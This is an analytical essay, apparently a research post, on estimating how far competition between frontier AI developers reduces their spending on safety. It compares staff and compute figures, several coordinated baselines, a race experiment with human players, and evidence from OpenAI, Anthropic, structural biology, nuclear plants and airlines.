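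Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still there as of August 2024. He was describing a narrow group concerned with future systems, whereas Olson's figure of 200 for March 2026 probably covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI's safety staff may well have grown over those 19 months, but the twelvefold difference between the two figures can't show by how much.

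The field count includes an estimate that technical FTEs grew about 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The compiler's totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, but that is probably too high, because the later edition included more organisations.

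Both rates are far below the growth rates of the leading companies. According to figures cited by one reader, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. If its safety team had grown by 25% a year, safety's share of staff would have fallen by about three quarters. But OpenAI's safety team may have grown at a different rate from the field, and many of the new employees weren't researchers.

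The conference tracker has the most consistent publication series because one model applied the same rules to every year. Its count rose from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025. That increase is too large to be only a change in labels, so published safety research has almost certainly grown. Finke's curves cover the companies themselves, but they could rise or fall because a company changed its publishing habits.

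No outsider has yet used one definition to count both the safety researchers and all researchers at a single developer over several successive years. A developer could publish those figures from its own staff records at almost no cost and without revealing anything useful to a rival.

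## Choosing a coordinated baseline

Better counts of compute and staff would show what share developers spend on safety now, but measuring a shortfall also requires an estimate of the share they would spend if they coordinated. The best argument against any single figure is that "coordination" could mean an agreed speed limit, a pause, a merger, a legal minimum for safety or a government plan for the whole industry, and each would lead to a different safety share.

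The proposals of 2026 are very far apart. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four rules that the US government could impose:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work.
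- A limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month.

A company that obeyed the pause might do no safety research. Under the minimum shares, safety would get at least 25 of the 30 points of compute that customers don't use, or 83%. The limits on models and on risk don't set a safety share. By pacing, Lifland means only delaying more capable AI, which a company can do without hiring more safety researchers.

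Existing coordination doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the White House Accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company could sign it and comply fully without changing the share of compute it devotes to safety, so the shortfall measured against that baseline is zero.

Even a single form of coordination can produce different safety shares at different times. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leading firm races until its models are a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races. An industry that coordinated this way would probably have a much higher safety share during the pauses than between them.

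All this is a good reason to reject any percentage quoted without its scenario, but not one quoted with it. Similarly, a doctor can measure how much a drug helps compared with no treatment or with an older drug, and both answers are useful as long as nobody mixes them up.

### The same developers maximising joint profit

The baseline that best fits the question about competition removes only the rivalry between developers. It keeps the same developers, owners, customers and laws, but the developers choose their safety spending to maximise their combined profit. Several race models have cooperative solutions of this kind.

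Maximising joint profit doesn't always require more safety investment than competition produces. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

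The reason is that an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The agency counts that business as a gain, but to the industry as a whole most of it is a transfer. Tsoy's formula for profits implies that, if the agencies still compete for sales, a cut in one agency's costs is worth more to that agency than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

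where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their services are. With γ at 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. Agencies that coordinated would therefore spend less on safety than they do now, and the shortfall would be negative.

The provider may underinvest in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully pay it for the benefits to the agencies. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, although they also sell directly to the public. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show how competition between providers affects safety investment. It also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

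A joint-profit baseline is likely to be low for catastrophes, because developers that coordinate still count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

### A planner who counts everyone's losses

A planner who maximises social welfare would count those losses in full. Suppose the frontier developers are together worth $5 trillion. A 1% chance of losing everything then costs their owners $50 billion in expectation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US policymakers use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. The planner would therefore pay up to about 680 times as much as the owners would to remove the same risk.

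Jones uses this idea to calculate how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. People in the model divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. The best share, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

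The full model gives a larger best share of GDP to spend. At its main settings, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best share is then 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Across simulations with randomly drawn settings, the best share averages above 8% and is at least 1% in most cases, but it can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones calculates all of these figures without giving any weight to future generations.

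The 15.8% figure is a share of GDP rather than of AI investment. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so 15.8% is $4.6 trillion a year, more than three times the $1.4 trillion a year in Goldman Sachs's forecast of $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. Even 1% of GDP, or $290 billion, would be about a fifth of that yearly AI spending. Jones's calculation covers everything a society might do about the risk, including work by governments and universities. It supports the view that society spends too little on safety, but developers could fall short of this standard even if they had no rivals.

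### A regulator dividing one lab's compute

Gan also looks for an optimum, but for how a single lab divides its compute, which makes the result easier to compare with a safety share. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, the split that the racing labs reached in Gan's other model. It therefore has the same 18 months of development and 75% chance of catastrophe as they did. A regulator then chooses a new split to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers can lose only a set fraction b of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no capability milestone can arrive more than 12 months late.

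In Gan's model, the value customers get grows with the square root of the compute that serves them. If they give up a fraction b of that value, their share of compute falls from 45% to 45% × (1 − b)². When all of the freed compute goes to safety,

safety share = 50% − 45% × (1 − b)²

Gan's main case sets b at 11.5%. Safety's share then rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Safety compute at the start is 66% below this baseline. If b were 34.5%, the same formula would give a safety share of 31% and a shortfall of 84%. Gan treats b as a policy choice, so the shortfall depends largely on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers.

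The best share also changes over time. If the regulator can switch once, the best rule Gan finds puts 25.8% of compute into safety until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, then returns to 5%. This rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to 52%. Early safety work protects against all the later risk, and early compute is worth less to customers because the models are weaker. The shortfall under this rule is 81% in the early stage and zero afterwards, so comparing a real lab with it requires knowing which stage the lab has reached.

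Safety's share of R&D compute also depends on where the extra compute comes from. Raising safety from 5% to 15% of all compute makes it 23% of R&D compute if the ten points come from customers (15 out of 65), and 27% if they come from capability research (15 out of 55). Gan finds that some should come from capability research if it uses more than 64% of the lab's compute. Anthropic's filing implies that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least 73% went to research, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work.

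None of these shortfalls isolates the effect of competition. Gan assumed the 5% starting share, and the lab in the model has no goals of its own. The model also has no rival that reacts to the lab, only a 12-month limit that represents one.

### A single merged project

Merging the developers would end both their rivalry and much of their duplicated work. Suppose five developers each use 94 units of compute for capabilities and 6 for safety, or 470 and 30 in total. If a merged project needed only 170 units for capabilities and kept all 30 for safety, the safety share would rise from 6% to 15%. The formula would then show that competition had caused a 60% shortfall, even though the amount of compute used for safety hadn't changed.

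Safety teams also repeat one another's work. If the merged project could do the same red-teaming and interpretability with 20 units instead of 30, its safety share would be 10.5%, and the share under competition would be 43% lower. Competition would then produce 50% more safety investment than the merger, but the same amount of safety research.

A merger would also remove customers' option to leave for a more reliable product, which gives competing developers one reason to invest in safety. And it might not end the race. The 12-month limit in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the leader, and a merger of only the American companies would leave their foreign rivals in place.

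### A binding minimum share

The proposed legal minimums require very different shares, although using one as the baseline would seem to avoid guessing what developers would choose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several ways of pacing a frontier lab, including the pause and the minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues propose. The table applies four such rules to a lab that starts with Gan's split.

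| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Safety's share of R&D compute | Shortfall in share | Shortfall in amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting split) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% | – | – |
| Safety minimum of 14.8%, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% | 89% | 80% |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 0% | 55% | 45% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
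| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 0% | 0% | 100% | undefined | undefined | undefined |

If all compute goes to customers, the lab does no R&D, and the formula for the shortfall divides by zero. The racing lab does some safety research and the paused lab does none. Lifland and colleagues see this pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, so it would be unfair to judge coordination in general by it, but it is still a real proposal for coordination.

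The 25% minimum is also measured differently from Anthropic's 6%. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work, so Lifland and colleagues would have them check that the company publishes all the code and results from the compute it counts toward the minimum, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to use that compute for capabilities research if its rivals can read the results. But it could count published safety work that also improves capabilities, and Anthropic's estimate leaves such work out.

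A minimum share also leaves developers free to race with the rest of their compute, as they do in Gan's model of three racing labs. The minimum therefore gives a baseline for a regulated race, not for a world where developers have stopped racing.

### A developer's own past

If a lab used 12% of its R&D compute for safety three years ago and uses 6% now, its shortfall against its own past is 50%. This comparison doesn't require imagining an agreement, and both figures come from the same lab and can follow the same rules. The weakness is that the lab was already competing three years ago. The share might also have fallen because of a larger budget or a new product line rather than fiercer competition.

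There are also few earlier figures to compare with. Anthropic's estimate covers a single week in July 2026, and the best-known earlier figure is a promise about future spending. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence. If it used four times as much compute over those four years as it had secured in 2023, it could have kept the pledge in full by spending only 5% of the total on alignment.

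### Dean and Larsen's paced company

Dean and Larsen explain their plan with a pair of invented disclosures, which give the most detailed picture of a developer before and after coordination. The percentages are shares of all compute and don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
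| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Treating non-capabilities R&D as safety work, the safety share of R&D compute is 4/68, or 5.9%, without pacing. With pacing it is 11/30, or 36.7%. The shortfall in the share is

D = 1 − 5.9/36.7 = 84%

Because total compute is the same in both cases, the shortfall in the amount is

D = 1 − 4/11 = 64%

The two differ because total R&D falls from 68 points to 30. Pacing multiplies safety compute by 2.75, and the smaller total multiplies safety's share of R&D by another 2.27. If the company had raised safety research to 11 points and left capabilities R&D at 64, the safety share would have been 14.7% and the shortfall 60%.

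Most of the compute that pacing frees goes to customers rather than safety research. Capabilities R&D loses 45 points, of which 32 go to customers, while non-capabilities R&D gains 7. Compute for the safeguard classifiers nearly triples, but so does the customer traffic they screen, so they use about as much compute per customer as before. Dean and Larsen want companies to move compute towards customers and safety research, but the basic plan doesn't specify how much each should get.

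Dean and Larsen chose these numbers as an illustration, and their website has a slider for changing the pace. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put stronger policies in place. The paced company is therefore neither a forecast of what developers would do nor Dean and Larsen's view of how much safety work is enough.

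### One observed share against many baselines

The choice of baseline matters most when the baselines are low. The table keeps the observed safety share at 6% of R&D compute and changes only the coordinated baseline.

| Baseline | Safety share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination changes nothing | 6% | 0% |
| The percentage in OpenAI's pledge | 20% | 70% |
| Gan's regulator, main case | 23% | 74% |
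| The researchers' one-third proposal | 33% | 82% |
| Dean and Larsen's paced company | 37% | 84% |
| Minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 83% | 93% |

Moving the baseline from 6% to 20% raises the shortfall by 70 percentage points, while moving it from 20% to 83% adds only another 23. The important disagreement is therefore over whether coordination would raise the share of R&D compute spent on safety a little or a lot. People who agree that coordinated developers would spend at least a fifth hardly need to settle the exact figure.

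The baseline can also be calculated from the shortfall D, by dividing 6% by 1 − D. The published range of 30% to 60% implies that coordinated developers would devote between 8.6% and 15% of R&D compute to safety. Every baseline in the table is higher than this range, except the one that assumes no change. Someone who accepts the 6% and defends the published range therefore has to believe that coordinated developers would do much less than researchers recommend. That is quite possible if the developers coordinate to maximise their own profits.

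The one-third proposal is the most familiar of these baselines. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues repeated it in 2024. They meant one third as a minimum, so the shortfall would be at least 82% if the share of funding they proposed were comparable with Anthropic's compute figure. The shortfall also depends heavily on what counts as safety work. The invented lab described earlier falls 80% short of one third if only safety research counts (a 6.7% share), and 40% short if training for good behaviour counts too (a 20% share).

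### Recommended, optimal and predicted shares

The baselines in that table represent different things. The one-third proposal is a recommendation, which its supporters can defend even if no company would ever agree to it. Gan's 14.8% of compute is the optimum for a particular objective and set of assumptions about risk. Measuring the shortfall caused by competition requires a prediction of what developers would actually spend under a particular agreement.

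Confusing the three can make competition look responsible for far more than it causes. Suppose developers now spend 6% on safety, would spend 9% if they maximised joint profit, and would spend 20% if a planner who counted everyone's losses were in charge. Suppose also that experts recommend 33%. The full gap can be written as a product of three ratios:

6/33 = 6/9 × 9/20 × 20/33

Competition accounts for the gap between 6% and 9%, a shortfall of one third. The gap between 9% and 20% comes from harm to outsiders, which developers ignore whether or not they compete. The gap between the planner's 20% and the experts' 33% comes from a disagreement between them. The experts may think the risk is greater, or they may be asking for more than they expect to get. Anyone who compared 6% with 33% and blamed competition for the whole gap would report a shortfall of 82%, and would expect an agreement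 among developers to achieve what only a law or a public programme could.

If a government turned a recommendation that a third of R&D compute go to safety into an enforced requirement, one third would be a good forecast of the share. But the requirement would have caused much of the increase, and some of it might have occurred even with a single developer that had no rivals.

The joint-profit baseline is best suited to isolating the effect of competition because it changes the fewest other things, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Gan and Dean and Larsen give numbers, but one set is for a regulator's choice and the other is illustrative. Tsoy compares competition with joint profit, but for firms that use AI models and only for everyday errors.

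### What developers say they would do

Developers know best how they would behave under an agreement. But when Anthropic remarked that its figures would shift under coordination, it did not say in which direction or by how much. The remark also covers its figures on automated research and the oversight of AI agents, and it would be true even if Anthropic only cut its capabilities compute and did no more safety work.

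The company's share-sale filing is clearer about what it wouldn't do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but that the rest of its pacing plan has to apply across the industry. On the same reading, Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its development. Both points fit the view that competition limits what the company is willing to give up for safety, but they don't show how much more it would spend without that limit. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, which would make sense in a document written for investors.

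Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would, on its own, delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on the five rules he proposes for everyone: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The five rules don't include a minimum safety share.

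Anthropic's rivals hadn't agreed to wait, so the delay is evidence that competition doesn't determine every decision the company makes. The delay's effect on the safety share depends on what Anthropic does with the chips pretraining would have used. Suppose pretraining would have used 40 of every 100 units of R&D compute and safety research uses 6.

- If all 40 units go to safety research, its share rises to 46% during the delay.
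- If they go to serving customers, the share rises to 10%, because total R&D compute has fallen to 60.
- If they go to other capabilities research, the share stays at 6%.

Even in the first case, six weeks of extra safety work would raise the year's average to only about 11%. Security work may also need many staff but few chips, in which case measuring safety work by its share of compute would miss most of it.

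A compute breakdown for those six weeks, using the same definitions as the July figure, would be the closest thing yet to an observed safety share under pacing. But it would still cover one company slowing down while the others raced. Fear of falling behind might make that company slow down less than it would under an agreement. Or it might put more of its compute into safety than it would if it had to keep that up for years.

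A conditional, numerical promise would be more informative. A developer could declare that if four named rivals each limited capabilities research to 20% of their compute, it would do the same and put at least 12% into safety research, by a published definition. An unenforceable promise would be weak evidence of what the company would do, because a company that wants permission to coordinate has an incentive to sound generous. If the promise became binding once the rivals accepted, the company would have to name a share it was willing to fund.

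## Evidence on whether competition causes the shortfall

A binding promise of that kind would show how much a developer is willing to spend under one agreement. But the gap between that amount and its current spending could have causes other than competition. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers need cases where competition varies for reasons unrelated to anyone's safety choices.

Suppose an analyst finds that developers in close races spend less on safety than developers with a comfortable lead. Competition may have caused the lower spending. The low spending may instead have caused the close race, if a developer caught up with the leader because it had always skimped on safety. Or a technical breakthrough may have both attracted new rivals and led every developer to move staff into products.

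Random assignment removes these problems, because chance alone decides who faces a rival. The next best thing is a law or an accident that exposes some firms to more competition and leaves similar firms alone. Then

effect of competition = (change in safety at exposed firms) − (change in safety at the other firms)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the safety share falls from 10% to 6% at firms exposed to competition and from 10% to 9% at the others. Competition then accounts for three of the four percentage points, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Frontier AI has no obvious second group, because the leading developers all compete with one another. A factory fire that delayed one developer's chips for six months, and so eased the pressure on its rivals, would be a usable substitute, but nobody has published an estimate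 based on such an event.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model into a game for people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted about nine rounds.

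A player's earnings in each round depended on both choices:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

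Under these rules, with nine rounds and a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival takes the whole prize and can expect 103. A pair that could make a binding agreement would do well to always choose Safe, but without one, each player has a strong reason to defect. When the maximum risk is only 10%, two always-Unsafe players can expect 61 each, so even a coordinated pair would have little reason to play safe.

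From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time. The rate was 64.0% in the group with a 10% maximum risk, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction.

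The rival's last move was a much better predictor. On average across situations, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. For players who had themselves just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high. In a second model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, they were only 1.3 times as high for these players, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from two reckless players being paired by chance.

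The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

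The experiment's main weakness is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk but not the competition. They also hadn't planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position in advance. Even the comparison between risk levels is unreliable, because they added the 10% group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

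Calculating a shortfall from these numbers requires an assumption about how often players would choose Safe without a rival. In the 60% group, the best agreement would have had both players choosing Safe every time. They chose it 44% of the time, so measured against that agreement the shortfall in safe choices is 56%. But this counts every Unsafe choice as an effect of competition, including those by people who misunderstood the rules or simply liked the higher payoff in each round. If a fifth of choices would have been Unsafe without a rival, the baseline is 80% and the shortfall is 45%. A control group that played the same game for a shared prize would measure this baseline, and it would be cheap to run.

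### OpenAI's pledge and the people who left

Events at AI developers are more relevant than a game played for £2, but they are much harder to interpret because each happened only once, at a company that had rivals both before and after.

OpenAI made its 20% compute pledge in July 2023 to a new "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

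The team existed for about ten months of the four years the pledge covered. On an even schedule, OpenAI would have owed it about a fifth of the promised compute by then. The refusals are therefore better evidence of a low priority than the failure to deliver the full amount.

Competition could easily explain the shortfall. ChatGPT had set off a rush for customers, and chips running alignment experiments couldn't serve them. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Leike complained on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is evidence of commercial pressure, but only part of that pressure comes from competitors, because a company with no rivals would also want to sell products.

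Internal conflict is another explanation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the firing. Three members focused on the safety of advanced AI then lost their seats. In any industry, a team whose leader has just tried to remove the chief executive would probably struggle to get resources such as chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that his own worries about the company's culture began before the firing, though he thought it "sealed the deal". So the conflict may have sped up a change already under way.

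Kokotajlo's count of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to 16, or by 47%, in a matter of months. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. The count leaves out some members of the dissolved team who moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and other OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its current models. An estimate would need to include them, as well as the number of capabilities researchers who left in the same period.

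Some of the departures didn't reduce the industry's safety work, because competition for staff moved people from one developer to another. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left that August, both went to Anthropic.

A company may also cut this kind of work because it now thinks the danger is smaller. Goldman notes that several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, consider fears of an AI catastrophe overblown. Managers who agreed would shrink a team working on that risk whether or not their company had rivals.

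*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported further departures in February 2026, when safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week. Resignations like these show that some well-informed people are unhappy with how their employers handle risk. They would be much better evidence about safety investment if the companies also published how many people they hired.

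### Shorter testing and conditional safeguards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate its most powerful models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

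Going from six months to one week cuts calendar time by about 96%, but the amount of testing may have fallen far less. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to better tools, including automated tests. If ten people once spent six months writing and running tests by hand, and software now runs the same tests over a weekend, testing takes less time without any loss of coverage. OpenAI also releases models more often than it did in 2023, and a small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new one.

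Better tools can't replace every kind of testing, though, because some dangerous abilities come to light only after people have worked with a model for weeks. A tester with five days would miss them. Calendar time is therefore a reasonable measure of open-ended exploration, even though it is a poor measure of routine checks. A developer could settle much of the dispute by publishing the staff hours, compute and number of days behind each evaluation.

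Clauses about competitors are more direct evidence that competition is a cause. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must meet conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In effect, the company has said that its precautions depend partly on those of its rivals, just as players' choices in the experiment depended on their rivals' last moves.

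But a developer with no interest in winning might write the same clause. If a careless rival has already released a model that helps people make a dangerous toxin, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm, because anyone who wants the help can get it from the first. Relaxing them could be a reasonable response to the change in risk. The clause would also reduce safety investment only when a company used it, and the framework doesn't specify by how much.

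Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is probably the best evidence of this kind. Some of its stronger safeguards now depend on what its rivals do, so Anthropic is giving competition as its reason for holding back in the policy itself. The change also hurt its reputation, which makes it more credible as evidence than an ordinary complaint about rivals.

Even here the effect on investment is unclear. A promise to pause uses no resources until something triggers it, so dropping the promise needn't have taken any chips or researchers from safety work. Anthropic's managers may also have changed their minds about the risk, which would have nothing to do with competition, or about how much good one company can do by stopping alone. That second belief is hard to separate from competition, because stopping alone does little good if rivals carry on. Anthropic has since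 delayed training a model while its rivals carried on, which would be surprising if competition alone drove its decisions.

These cases are also a biased sample, because reporters sometimes write about a team that was refused chips but rarely about one that got them. The cases are suggestive, but several come from the same few companies, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be. None of them shows by what percentage competition reduces safety investment.

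### Racing for protein structures

Structural biology, unlike AI, has a group of researchers who do similar work to their peers but care much less about being first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public database, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used those scores to measure how racing affects quality.

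They first predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using facts that researchers knew before they started. Proteins with high potential drew more competitors. They were about 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins with low potential, for which the chance was about 6%. Ordinary laboratories finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores usually vary.)

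Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia that aimed to map as many structures as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers, so they had much less to gain from winning a race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. The estimated effect of competition is the difference between the two groups, which is about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of time.

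Comparing human proteins with those from other species also suggests that competition lowers quality. Human proteins are no more complex, but researchers are more likely to race to study them because they may be useful in medicine. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Both comparisons may also reflect differences between the proteins themselves. The consortia chose different and generally simpler proteins, and human proteins may differ from others in ways nobody measured.

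Hill and Stein therefore ran an experiment that varied competition at random. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that a rival team was almost certainly working on something similar, and half that this was very unlikely. The 309 who replied expected to spend 11 months on the project with a rival and 17 without one. With a rival, they also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting, with an index of six kinds of check 3.4% lower. In a larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers across several sciences, competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced checks in most.

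The cut in time is about 35%, ten times the cut in checks. Scientists who feel rushed apparently still plan to do most of the items on the list but leave less time for all of them. If AI developers behave similarly, counting the evaluations they run before a release would miss most of the effect, which would appear in how long each evaluation lasted and how carefully people followed up on odd results.

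That 35% falls within the published range of 30 to 60% for AI, but only by coincidence. It applies to the whole length of a project, most of which isn't spent on checking, and it compares having a rival with having none, rather than with coordination among several rivals. It also comes from answers about an imaginary project, given by the roughly one in ten biologists who chose to reply.

Hill and Stein found that improved versions deposited later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. These repairs were expensive because improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment, and Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI developer can also patch a chatbot that invents legal citations, but it can't undo a catastrophe that a failure has already caused, so the same amount of rushing could do far more harm in AI.

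### Nuclear plants and airlines

Beginning in the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The rest stayed under price regulation, which created a natural experiment. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, but *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved.

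The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction. Workers were also exposed to less radiation. Running less doesn't explain these improvements, because generation rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales, according to separate research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram cited in Hausman (2014). Hausman's explanation is that the new owners had more to lose, since a running reactor earned them a great deal of money and an unsafe one might have to shut down. Under the old rules, utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers.

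The size of the improvement is in doubt, partly because unsafe events are rare, which makes the estimates noisy. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, competition did no detectable harm, which is evidence against the fear that it always cuts safety.

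Neither side could measure the risk of a meltdown, which matters most and is the closest parallel to an AI catastrophe. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. That seems reasonable for a reactor, where fires and malfunctions are often the first steps towards an accident, but it is less reasonable for an AI model, which could be very reliable in everyday use and still behave dangerously in an untested situation.

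Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, because owners wouldn't pay the full cost of a disaster. The result might not hold for a plant about to close anyway, since its owner would have little future profit to protect.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found evidence for a similar worry about firms in financial trouble. Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's profit margin in one year with its accidents in the next. Airlines with lower profits had higher accident rates, particularly the smaller ones. Using the previous year's profit helps rule out accidents as the cause of the low profits, but bad management could still have made an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

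Accidents were rare here too. The average airline had 1.35 a year, and a fatal one only about every six years, so Rose had to rely mostly on nonfatal accidents. There are only a handful of AI developers, and their history is much shorter, so a similar study of serious AI accidents would have almost no data.

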